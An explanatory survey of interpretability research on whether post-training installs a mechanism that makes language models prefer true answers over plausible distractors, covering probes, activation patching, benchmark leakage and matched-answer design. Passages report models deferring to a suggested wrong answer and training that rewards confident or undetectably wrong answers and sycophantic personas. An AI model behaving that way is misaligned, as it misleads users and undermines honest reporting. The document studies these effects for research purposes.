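# Does post-training give language models an internal mechanism for choosing true answers over plausible ones?

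## The question and its background

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers first train a base model on a very large body of text. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, which is called post-training. Post-trained models often give the correct answer where a wrong one would have sounded just as plausible. Whether post-training builds an identifiable part of the model that makes this choice is a question for interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

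*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) includes a question that describes an American guitarist and rock singer, the son of an actor, and asks for the surname that follows "Elvis". The correct answer is Perkins. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) records that GPT-4 chose the tempting wrong answer, Presley, whose father was not an actor. Suppose another model answers Perkins. It may have a truth selector, meaning an internal component that responds to the fact that Perkins is correct and makes the model favor that name over Presley. Or the training text may simply have made "Perkins" the likelier word after "son of an actor", without anything in the model responding to truth as such. The answer would be the same in either case, so it cannot show which explanation is right. The question is also not a fair test, because Presley is much more famous than Perkins. A fair test needs a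 plausible distractor, meaning a wrong answer that fits the question about as well as the right one in type, style and familiarity.

### How a model arrives at an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. LLaMA-2-7B, a small model that recurs in this literature, has 32 layers and a residual stream vector with 4,096 entries.

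A layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions to the current one, for instance from "actor" to the place where the surname must come. The MLP works on one position at a time. It consists of thousands of neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the vector and adds a fixed vector in proportion to the response. Geva and colleagues showed in 2021 that MLP layers behave like key-value memories, in which the key is the input pattern and the value makes certain output words more likely (recounted in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues, 2025).

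After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into one number per token in the vocabulary, the logit. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their sum gives probabilities. If *z* stands for a logit and each name is a single token, then

log P(Perkins) − log P(Presley) = *z*(Perkins) − *z*(Presley),

because both probabilities have the same sum underneath and it cancels. This difference is the truth margin. A model that gives Perkins 0.2 and Presley 0.6 has a margin of log(0.2/0.6), about −1.1. Since every head and neuron adds to the same stream, a researcher can ask how much each of them contributed to the margin, up to a rescaling step just before the output. That is what makes a search for a truth selector feasible at all.

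Doubling every logit moves the margin to −2.2 and raises the odds for Presley from 3:1 to 9:1. If Perkins, the correct answer, had already been ahead, the same doubling would have widened his lead. This general rise in confidence is called sharpening, and it can look like a growing preference for truth if most test questions are ones the base model already got right.

### What post-training trains on

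Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on written examples of good answers. The objective is still to predict the next token, and only the text is different.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people mark the better of two answers to the same prompt. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then answers many prompts, and training makes it more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

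Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same comparisons without a reward model. If *m* is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, and *m*₀ is the same quantity in a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, DPO minimises −log σ(β(*m* − *m*₀)), where σ is the logistic function and β a constant. When the preferred answer is correct and the rejected one is a plausible distractor, *m* is the truth margin, and DPO raises it directly without specifying how the network should do so.

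Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the human judge with a program that checks a final number against the answer key or runs tests on code. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu et al., 2026) describes SFT followed by reinforcement learning as the dominant way to train today's reasoning models.

### Why one might expect a truth selector, and why not

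Post-training might produce a mechanism for choosing true answers because verifiers reward only correct results, and human raters usually prefer a correct answer to a wrong one when they can tell the difference. Training also covers many topics, so a single component that made correct answers more likely on all of them would earn reward even on questions that had not appeared in training, whereas corrections to individual facts would not. There is also some behavioural evidence. OpenAI found that the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but that it improved greatly after RLHF.

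That evidence is weaker than it looks. OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions. And on the multiple-choice parts of a set of school and professional exams, the base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 had nearly the same average scores, 73.7% and 74.0%. A component that favoured correct answers in general should have raised the exam score too, unless there were few questions that the base model got wrong despite knowing the answer.

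*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that training on human ratings can favour errors that raters can't detect. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models inherit this preference. Such training could just as well produce a mechanism that picks answers that look correct as one that picks true answers. The two mechanisms would pick the same answer to most ordinary questions.

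Post-training may also have little left to do. Base models already store many facts, and Du and colleagues found that post-training hardly changes where a model stores them. Hu and colleagues report a related dispute about reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues found that RLVR-trained models do better than their base models with one attempt at each problem, but that the base models catch up with enough attempts, as one would expect if training had concentrated probability on solutions the base models could already produce. Another group found solutions after reinforcement learning that the base model did not produce. Later experiments on synthetic tasks suggest that both findings can be right, and that reinforcement learning extends what a model can do when SFT has first taught it the elementary skills. These results concern reasoning problems, where a model can work its way to an answer.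 Recalling who Elvis Perkins's father was involves less working out, so the view that training concentrates existing probability seems the more natural default.

### Early history, 2021 to 2023

The studies in this part tested models that newer ones have long since replaced, but the way researchers frame the question still comes from these studies.

Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions in 38 categories to elicit what they called imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because people often write them. In their example, a question about smashing a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 said something true but unhelpful about glass, and the largest said that seven years of bad luck would follow. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same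 family. A larger model fits its training text more closely, including the common errors in it, so Lin and colleagues suggested training on an objective other than imitation.

Two features of the test limit what a high score can mean. The researchers kept 437 of the questions because GPT-3 tended to fail them, and they acknowledged that some may therefore exploit odd wording rather than imitation. The free-answer version also counts "I don't know" as truthful, so a model can raise its score by hedging more, without getting better at choosing true answers over false ones. The multiple-choice version, which compares the probabilities of set answers, comes closer to measuring the truth margin, and no model did significantly better on it than random guessing.

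A second line of work dealt with calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that base models of up to 52 billion parameters were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, as long as the prompt labeled the options with letters. OpenAI reported that the GPT-4 base model was also well calibrated, and that post-training considerably damaged its calibration. Many people blamed RLHF, but *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning (a form of SFT) did significant harm and that the RLHF that followed did little more. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats the general complaint that post-training harms calibration.

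Kadavath and colleagues also found that their RLHF models looked miscalibrated, but on several tests a single temperature adjustment, which divides all the logits by one constant, largely fixed the problem. This adjustment shrinks every margin between answers without changing which answer leads, so much of the miscalibration on those tests looks like sharpening. A truth selector could still be working alongside it, because a model may change its choices and still be well calibrated after rescaling.

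The third line of research examined models' internal activations. Burns and colleagues took yes-no questions, attached both answers to each, and recorded the model's activations for the two versions. They subtracted the average "yes" activation from the "yes" versions and the average "no" activation from the "no" versions, so that the answer word itself would not reveal which version was which. Then, without using labels, they fitted a probe, a simple classifier on activations, so that the probabilities of the two versions would add up to one and would not both be one half. The probe reached 71.2% accuracy on average, against 67.2% for the models' own outputs after a correction for bias toward one answer. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the prompt, the output accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy held steady. Most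 of the other models hardly reacted to the misleading prefix, so this part of the result rests largely on UnifiedQA.

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier on labelled statements about some topics and tested it on a topic it had not seen. It classified 71% to 83% of statements correctly, depending on the model. Levinstein and Herrmann soon showed that it failed on statements containing "not". A classifier that fails on these statements has probably learned something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences, such as a familiar pairing of words, rather than truth itself. Negation has been a standard check since then, and *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that a probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements generalizes to new topics.

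### Why training rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain plausible errors by statistics and incentives, without looking inside any model. They first consider the base model. Let *V* be the set of valid strings and *E* the set of plausible errors. Treat the model as a classifier that accepts a string whenever its probability exceeds 1/|*E*|, and test this classifier on an even mixture of valid text and random errors. The rate at which the model generates errors then obeys

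error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ,

where δ measures miscalibration at that one threshold. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small, because if it were large a simple rescaling of the probabilities would lower the training loss. For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates to each right one, the middle term is small as well. What remains is that a model unable to tell valid dates from invalid ones must produce invalid ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data occur only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

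This classifier is just a threshold on the model's output probabilities, not a part of the network, and the theorem holds for any model regardless of its internals.

The argument about post-training is that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. They propose stating a confidence target *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. A model with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) from answering, which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

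Right-or-wrong grading also rewards sharpening, which means giving the likelier answer more often. If a calibrated model assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two answers, sampling between them earns 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 points per question on average, while always giving the likelier answer earns 0.60. The model can make this gain without any component that responds to truth. Evidence of a truth selector would have to come from the 40% of such questions where the likelier answer is wrong, because sharpening lowers the score on those.

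### Storing, representing and selecting

Discussions of what a model "knows" often conflate three things. A model stores a fact when its weights allow it to recover the fact from a suitable prompt. It represents the truth of a statement when its activations while processing the statement differ systematically depending on whether the statement is true. It selects by truth when that difference in activations changes which answer it gives.

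Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, came close to separating these in one experiment. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt with two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by the unlabelled claim that Chicago is in Canada. A second prompt replaced Chicago with Toronto, which makes the claim true. In a procedure called activation patching, they copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one position and one layer at a time, and measured how far each copy moved the output from FALSE toward TRUE. Three groups of activations mattered. The first was at the city's name and probably carried the city's identity. The second was at the end of the statement and its full stop, and Marks and Tegmark took it to represent whether the statement was true. The third was at the final position and already encoded the word the model was about to output.

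They also had reason to think that truth is distinct from likelihood. LLaMA-2-70B assigns France the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". Truth and log-probability correlate at −0.63 across their negated statements about cities and at −0.89 across those about Spanish words. A direction that separates true from false statements in these datasets therefore cannot merely track how probable the text is.

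Even so, the task was to judge a finished statement. Choosing between Perkins and Presley is different, because the model has to produce the name before there is a complete statement to judge. A signal that forms at the full stop comes too late to affect the choice of the word before it. It could help only if the model assessed candidates in advance or if the prompt already listed them.

Azaria and Mitchell give three reasons why a model can produce a statement and still register it as false. Models generate text one token at a time, so an early word can leave no good way to finish the sentence. After "Pluto is the smallest", for example, GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is wrong. Probability may also be split among many correct phrasings, making a single wrong one more likely than any of them. Finally, models usually sample from their probabilities instead of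 taking the most likely word, so they can produce a false statement even when a true one is more likely.

*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) measures the gap between representing true answers and selecting them. On TruthfulQA, a probe on LLaMA's activations was 40% more accurate than the model's generated answers. Some of that gap is expected, since judging a supplied answer is easier than writing one. The researchers then shifted the activations along directions associated with truth during generation, to bring more of this information into the output. They took the results to suggest that the model had already learned a representation of what is true during pretraining, even where its answers were false. If so, a truth selector built by post-training would mainly add a connection from that existing representation to the choice of the next word.

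## Stating the claim so that evidence could count against it

The claim that post-training gives a model a mechanism for choosing true answers over plausible ones is too vague to test. A researcher could count a neuron that responds to correct answers as support, but could also find nothing and suppose that the mechanism is somewhere else. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which works with small transformers, describes the same weakness in many claims about what a given component does: a sceptical reader cannot tell a real mechanism from a story fitted to noise. Its remedy is to set numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that a claim that misses its threshold has failed and nobody can quietly replace it with a weaker one.

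Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, did similar work on when an internal representation deserves to be called a belief. They ask for accuracy (the representation is mostly right where the model ought to know the answer), coherence (it is consistent under negation and rephrasing), uniformity (the same way of reading it works in every domain) and use (the output depends on it). Accuracy is weak evidence by itself because test sets have to contain settled facts, and among settled facts truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier is an example, since it failed on negated sentences.

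These standards apply to one model at a time. They do not require the representation to be in a particular place or to result from post-training, but the claim about a truth selector requires both.

### Five conditions

A part of a post-trained model is a truth selector installed by post-training if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It separates true from plausible. The part responds differently to a correct answer and to its plausible distractor. If it tells correct answers only from wrong ones that are less plausible, it is tracking plausibility.
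2. It is localised. A small set of heads, neurons or directions carries most of the effect on the truth margin. If random sets of the same size from the same layers carry as much, the claim fails.
3. It is causal. Removing the part lowers the truth margin and activating it raises the margin. A part from which a probe reads truth perfectly, but whose removal changes nothing, does not qualify.
4. It is specific. The model still writes grammatically, follows the requested format and recalls uncontested facts when the part is gone. If these abilities suffer as well, the part is general machinery.
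5. It is new. The part is absent from the base model, or has no effect on the margin there. If removing the same part from the base model lowers its margins by a similar amount, pretraining built it.

It makes sense to report the conditions separately, each with its own threshold, because failing each one means something different. A component that existed before post-training may still select true answers, so the claim would be wrong only about its origin. If the model has no localised component, it may still favour true answers through small changes spread across the whole network.

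### Rival explanations and what they predict

Several other accounts would also explain why a post-trained model gives better answers.

| Hypothesis | In the base model | In the post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| New truth selector | Part absent, or removing it leaves the margin alone | Removing it lowers the margin, whichever answer was ahead |
| Inherited unchanged | Removing the part lowers the margin | Removing it lowers the margin by the same amount |
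| Inherited and strengthened | Removing the part lowers the margin a little | Removing the same part lowers it more |
| Inherited but read differently | Truth signal present, but altering it leaves the margin alone | Altering the same signal moves the margin |
| Sharpening | Margins have the same signs but are smaller | Every margin is larger in the direction it already had |
| Change of format or persona | A prompt that sets up a careful expert closes most of the gap | The gain shrinks when the prompt sets up a different speaker |
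| Compliance with the user | An answer suggested in the prompt has little influence | The margin moves toward the suggested answer, right or wrong |

If the mechanism came from pretraining and post-training left it unchanged, that would fit Du and colleagues' finding that post-training hardly alters where a model stores facts. But it wouldn't explain why the answers improve, so this account would have to be combined with one of the others.

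The most detailed case of strengthening comes from a task unrelated to truth. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave LLaMA-7B sentences that placed objects in seven lettered boxes and asked what one box contained. They found 72 attention heads that kept the model's full accuracy of 66% when they replaced every other head's output with its average. Two versions of the model fine-tuned on arithmetic scored 82%, and the same 72 heads alone reached 73% and 72% in those versions. Random sets of heads scored almost nothing.

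Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhances an existing mechanism, because the original 72 heads recover at least 88% of the fine-tuned models' performance. But the gain from fine-tuning matters more than total performance for judging whether the mechanism is new. Fine-tuning raised performance by 16 percentage points, and the original heads alone recover only 6 or 7 of those points. A new search of the two fine-tuned models found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports a similar mixture in GPT-2, where existing components became stronger and other components began to duplicate their function.

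Some evidence counts against inheritance. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found only small, local changes, but mainly in artificial settings. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) criticizes earlier studies for often using tasks that the base model could already do, in one case about 98% of the time. On mathematical tasks that left room for improvement, it found new circuits, and changes in the connections between components mattered more than changes in the components themselves. A comparison of individual neurons could easily miss a truth selector made of new connections.

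Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, describe a signal that is already present in a base model but has an effect only after post-training. They studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model breaks off with a word such as "Wait" and tries another approach. They ran the base model Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning text, averaged its activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, and subtracted the average over the whole text to get a direction. When they added this direction to the activations of a reasoning model fine-tuned from the same base, it backtracked far more often. The base model did not backtrack when they added either this direction or one derived from the reasoning model.

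The experiment tested only one pair of models, and the direction was often active without any backtracking. Random noise also produced some backtracking, though less. The base model's lack of backtracking is also hard to interpret, since that model may simply rarely write "Wait". Truth margins avoid this problem because both models assign probabilities to the true answer and the plausible one.

If a truth direction behaved in the same way, the representation of truth would predate post-training, and only its connection to the answer would be new. A researcher has to say in advance whether the fifth condition refers to the representation or the connection. The connection is the better candidate, since base models seem to represent truth already. Choosing it also fits the more general view in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) that base models already have the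 mechanisms for reasoning and learn from training when to use them. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) cites five studies for the related claim that reasoning training reuses existing representations.

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah propose the persona account, in which a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. Part of their evidence is that injecting internal features active on text about secretive or sycophantic people makes the Assistant secretive or sycophantic too. *Story Imprinting* (2026) adds that fine-tuning on third-person stories about human characters can transfer the characters' traits to the Assistant. Post-training might therefore make a model more truthful by making it portray a more careful speaker. In that case, the part responsible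 should also affect tone and hedging, and would fail the test of specificity. Prompting offers another check, since Marks and colleagues recall that fourteen sample conversations in the prompt were once enough to turn a base model into a rudimentary assistant. If such a prompt raises the truth margin as much as post-training does, we don't need to suppose that post-training adds a new part.

Compliance can also look like truthfulness, because people who ask questions usually want correct answers. A prompt that favours a wrong answer can help distinguish them. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) put a sentence before 2,116 multiple-choice questions stating that a domain expert had settled on a particular wrong option. Three models then chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often than their baseline of about 22%. If these models contain a truth selector, that sentence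 overrode it on most questions. However, the sentence reports an expert's opinion rather than the user's wishes, and without a comparison of base and post-trained versions, the result cannot show that post-training caused the deference.

### Telling sharpening from selection

A simple regression illustrates the difference between sharpening and selection, although it is not an established test. For each question, take the truth margin in both models and fit

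post-trained margin = *a* × base margin + *b*.

Sharpening gives *a* above 1 and *b* near 0. A truth selector gives *b* above 0.

The reason lies in what the training rewards. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, analyse sharpening through training that maximises a reward *r* while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its base version. The ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to its base probability times exp(*r*/β). Taking logarithms and subtracting the distractor from the correct answer gives

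post-trained margin = base margin + (*r*(correct) − *r*(distractor))/β.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) states the same relation in terms of the reward gap, which equals β times the change in the margin. If the reward is the base model's own log-probability, the reward gap is the base margin, so *a* = 1 + 1/β and *b* = 0. If a checker instead scores the correct answer 1 and the distractor 0, then *a* = 1 and *b* = 1/β. *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (2025) likewise links training on a model's own feedback to raising its probabilities to a power, which multiplies every margin by that power.

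If two questions have base margins of +1 and −1, sharpening with *a* = 2 gives +2 and −2, while a selector with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5 gives +1.5 and −0.5. On the question that the base model gets wrong, the correct answer starts with 27% of the probability split between it and the distractor. Sharpening reduces this to 12%, and the selector raises it to 38%. The distractor still leads in both cases, so a count of correct answers would show no difference. With these values, the selector changes the leading answer only where the base margin was between −0.5 and 0.

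A positive *b* could have causes other than a truth selector. Post-training might have corrected individual facts, so the test should use questions from outside the post-training data. It might also have taught the model to prefer a style that correct answers happen to share. Because *b* describes only the outputs, linking it to a part of the network requires intervening on that part. Removing a selector should lower both positive and negative margins, while removing a part that controls confidence should move both toward zero.

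Regression to the mean can create a false *b*. A model's margin on a fixed prompt is exactly repeatable, but it varies with the wording, and a question with a margin of −1 under one wording will tend to have a higher margin under another. Suppose underlying margins are normally distributed across questions with mean 1 and variance 1, and wording adds independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Questions selected for a measured margin of −1 then have an average underlying margin of 0, so under a new wording the base model will appear to improve on them by one point on average, without any training.

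The error also affects a regression on all the questions. Base and chat models usually need different prompts, so their wording noise may be independent. If it is, and post-training only doubles every underlying margin, the fitted line has *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, as one would expect from a selector.

Measuring the base model under two wordings solves much of the problem, because the researcher can choose questions with one measurement and analyse them with the other. The slope from regressing one base measurement on the other shows how large the distortion is. In this example it is 0.5, and dividing the fitted slope of 1 by 0.5 recovers *a* = 2. The average margin is 1 before training and 2 after it, so with *a* = 2, *b* returns to 0.

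### Evidence that is specific to truth

An intervention can move the margin for reasons that have nothing to do with truth. Eftekharizadeh worked out a standard for this problem in a different setting. After the models had answered the questions with the expert's supposed opinion, they had to explain their answers, and the issue was whether the computation behind the explanation used the cue that had caused the answer. The standard compares each intervention with a control that comes from the same procedure but carries no information about the variable in question. Only the excess over the control counts as evidence:

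specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of the control.

Without such controls, several results would have looked convincing. Copying activations from the answering stage into the explaining stage moved the output by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the cue itself. But activations from a run with a different cue moved it by 0.189, so almost none of the effect depended on which cue was used. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing a direction that encoded the cue very accurately had a small effect, though a larger one than erasing a random direction with similar geometry. But when Eftekharizadeh used the same method to fit a direction to scrambled cue labels, erasing that direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

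The scrambled-label control can also be used for truth. A researcher can randomly swap which answer in each pair counts as correct, fit the direction again and repeat the intervention. Plausibility is the main competing explanation, so a direction fitted to the base model's preferred answer would make a useful second control. The donor comparison also applies, with the effect of a donor run in which the answer is correct compared to the effect of one in which it is wrong. This comparison is particularly important when the activations come from another model, because they may disturb the output whatever they represent.

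Researchers should also measure how much each intervention changes the activations. Erasing a direction removes only the activations' component along it, so erasing two directions of equal length can produce edits of very different sizes. Llama-3.2-1B met Eftekharizadeh's criterion on one type of intervention, but the real edit was about three times as large as one control edit and twelve times as large as the other. This difference in size could explain the result.

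The decision rule also carries over, although its cutoff is a matter of judgment. The control had to produce less than half of the real effect, with the upper end of a 95% confidence interval also below half. Eftekharizadeh fixed the rule and the layer in advance and ran the final analysis once on held-out questions. This precaution mattered for Llama-3.2-1B, where erasing the cue direction appeared to have an effect on the selection questions but not on the final ones. Failing the test means only that the effect is "not established"; showing that there is no effect requires adequate statistical power and an equivalence test.

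In the original setting, Eftekharizadeh could insert the cue, change the option it named and measure the effect on the answer. That is not possible here, because nobody can change whether an answer is true while leaving the question alone. The nearest substitute is to change the question so that the distractor becomes correct. For instance, asking for the Elvis who lived at Graceland makes Presley right and Perkins wrong. But this also changes the words that make each name likely, so a single reversal proves little. The test needs many reversals on unrelated topics, with wording that does not consistently favour the correct answer.

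## Building matched answers and checking the behaviour first

Searching inside the network for a mechanism only makes sense if post-training changes which answer the model favours when a true answer and a false one are both plausible. Researchers can check this from the outputs alone by comparing the truth margins of the base and post-trained models on pairs in which the correct answer has no advantage except being correct.

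### Matching the two answers

Both answers should be the same type, such as surnames of singers or cities in one country. Perkins and Presley meet this condition but differ greatly in frequency. A researcher can estimate frequency by counting each name in an open training corpus, or use Wikipedia page views as a rough substitute. A researcher can also measure the probability the base model assigns to each name after a neutral prompt, such as "The next name on the list is".

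Exact matches are rare, so it helps to use each pair twice with the roles exchanged. Ankara is the capital of Turkey and Istanbul is its largest city, so each name can be the right answer to one question and the distractor for the other. Suppose the log-probability of answer *a* to question *q* is *f*(*a*) + *s*(*a*, *q*), where *f* covers the name's familiarity and its association with Turkey, and *s* covers how well it fits what the question asks. The truth margins are

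capital: *f*(Ankara) − *f*(Istanbul) + *s*(Ankara, capital) − *s*(Istanbul, capital)

largest city: *f*(Istanbul) − *f*(Ankara) + *s*(Istanbul, largest) − *s*(Ankara, largest).

Exchanging the roles removes only part of the plausibility problem. The *f* terms cancel in the average, so Istanbul's greater fame no longer matters, but the *s* terms still include common word pairings, such as "Ankara" with "capital", which may have nothing to do with a representation of truth.

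Answer length also affects the comparison, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which puts longer answers at a disadvantage. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens creates the opposite problem. Suppose a rare name splits into three tokens with probabilities 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95, and its rival is a single token with probability 0.1. The rival is about twice as probable, but the rare name has a much higher average per token because its later tokens are easy to predict once the first has appeared. The simplest solution is to keep only pairs with the same number of tokens and different first tokens. Single-token answers are best, since the whole margin then arises at one position.

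### How TruthfulQA leaked

Phrasing is the hardest property to match, and mismatches can reveal the correct answer, as in TruthfulQA. The original multiple-choice version put one correct answer beside several wrong ones, many of which were paraphrases of each other. TurnTrout (2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the question. The tree rules out any option that implies another option and looks for the odd one out. If "Jesus turned water into wine" were correct, "water can be turned into wine" would be too, so the first can't be the only right answer.

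The benchmark's creators responded with a repaired version that gives one correct and one incorrect answer to each of 790 questions. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) tested whether its correct and incorrect answers still differed in style. They measured six features of each answer: whether it opens with a negation, its number of negations, its amount of hedging, its word count, its average token length and the variety of its words. A logistic regression on these features identified correct answers with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. The regression did not use the questions, and the researchers always kept both answers to a question together in either the training or the test data.

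Most of the signal came from negation. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This is because the questions are about misconceptions, and the right response to a misconception is often "no". But a neuron that simply made "No" more likely would raise the truth margin on this benchmark, and removing it would lower the margin, so the neuron could look like a truth selector in several of the usual tests.

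To clean the set, Namjoo and colleagues scored each pair on how strongly its style difference reinforced the pattern in the whole set. They removed the pair with the highest score and refitted the classifier, repeating this until the classifier performed close to chance. Then they put back any pair that didn't move the classifier away from chance. This left 476 pairs, on which the classifier was 52.2% accurate using the six features. The ranking of 14 open models stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.915.

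They also trained classifiers on each set and tested them on new questions whose false answers had the style typical of true ones. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B scored 26.7% after training on the full set, so it must often have chosen answers by style rather than truth. After training on the cleaned set, it scored 45.0%, still below chance.

Passing a six-feature audit does not rule out other cues. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on the answer choices alone, and it reached 83% on the repaired TruthfulQA. Not all of this is leakage, because the model could have used its knowledge of the world to recognise that "Water cannot be turned into wine" is true without seeing the question. *BenchMarker* (2026) addresses a similar ambiguity by prompting models to guess the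 question from the choices. It flags an item only if they choose the right answer but guess the wrong question.

Short names avoid much of this difficulty, because "Ankara" by itself is neither true nor false. If every pair appears twice, once with each name as the correct answer, no classifier given only the two names can score above 50% on the complete set. A researcher who cannot arrange this should at least train a strong classifier on the finished pairs without the questions.

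Using a language model to write the distractors needs extra caution. Chandak and colleagues compared MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions with four options, with MMLU-Pro, for which GPT-4-Turbo wrote additional wrong options to bring the number to ten. Their model, which saw the options but not the question, scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. They point out that a model may not use such shortcuts when it can see the question, but the risk remains for a study of mechanisms, because a probe or a search over neurons will pick up any difference between the two sets of answers.

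### One distractor or many

Even a perfectly matched pair of answers can mislead if the model has many other ways to be wrong. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error. Krestnikov first argued that such models prefer truth when errors are hard to compress, meaning no short rule generates them. In the revised version, Krestnikov withdraws the claim that compressibility drives the preference, because much of the apparent effect came from comparing the correct answer with a single wrong one.

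Suppose a model merely reproduces the frequencies in its training text, and an error could take any of *N* equally likely forms. It gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.5/*N*. The truth margin against any one of them is then log *N*, which is about 2.5 for *N* = 12, even though the model has no preference for truth. Krestnikov therefore compared the correct answer with all the errors that the generator could produce:

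share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false)).

A model that only reproduces frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure, whatever *N* is. Models with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a share of 59.0% against random errors. Against the single error in the training text, the share was 77.6%, and the correct solution had the higher average log-probability per token in 87.4% of pairs. For smaller models the share was below 50%, partly because they gave some probability to strings that never occurred in training.

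One of the withdrawn experiments shows the problem clearly. When the errors came from two false rules instead of one, the models preferred the correct solution in 79% of pairs, up from 47%, but the share hardly moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%.

When a single false rule produced all the errors of one type, the models in the main experiments showed no preference for the correct solution. They preferred it in slightly under 50% of pairs, and most of the gap from 50% disappeared when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. Frequency had a large effect. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. With one false rule of a different design, the models did prefer the correct solution, so the consistency of the errors may not fully explain the result.

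Later experiments used models with up to 3.08 billion parameters and scored every condition against the same list of errors. The correct share was about 55% when the choice of error was unpredictable. It fell to about 44% when the last digit of one number in the problem determined the error, a pattern the models could learn. Even then, the correct solution was more likely than the specific error used in training.

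These models had no post-training and saw only artificial problems, so the percentages won't carry over to production models. The results do suggest that pretraining alone gives little protection against consistent, common falsehoods, such as popular myths. Random wrong names and popular myths may therefore start from quite different base margins, so it makes sense to analyse them separately.

The number of possible errors also matters when comparing a model before and after post-training. Suppose the base model gives the correct answer and its distractor a probability of 0.2 each. After post-training, the correct answer still has 0.2, but the distractor has 0.1 and two other wrong answers have gained 0.05 each. The truth margin has risen from 0 to 0.69, although the correct answer is no more likely. Reporting the share over a list of distractors alongside the margin would show this. Acceptable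 variants of the correct answer, such as "Perkins" and "Elvis Perkins", should be counted together for the same reason.

### Checking that the model knows the fact

If a model has never learned the correct answer, its error is a gap in knowledge rather than a failure to select the truth. The check for this knowledge should use the base model, since a fact that only the post-trained model can recall may have come from the post-training data. A researcher can ask for the fact in several wordings and count it as known if the base model gets most of them right. The researcher must measure the margin on a wording not used in the check, so that chance successes there do not bias it.

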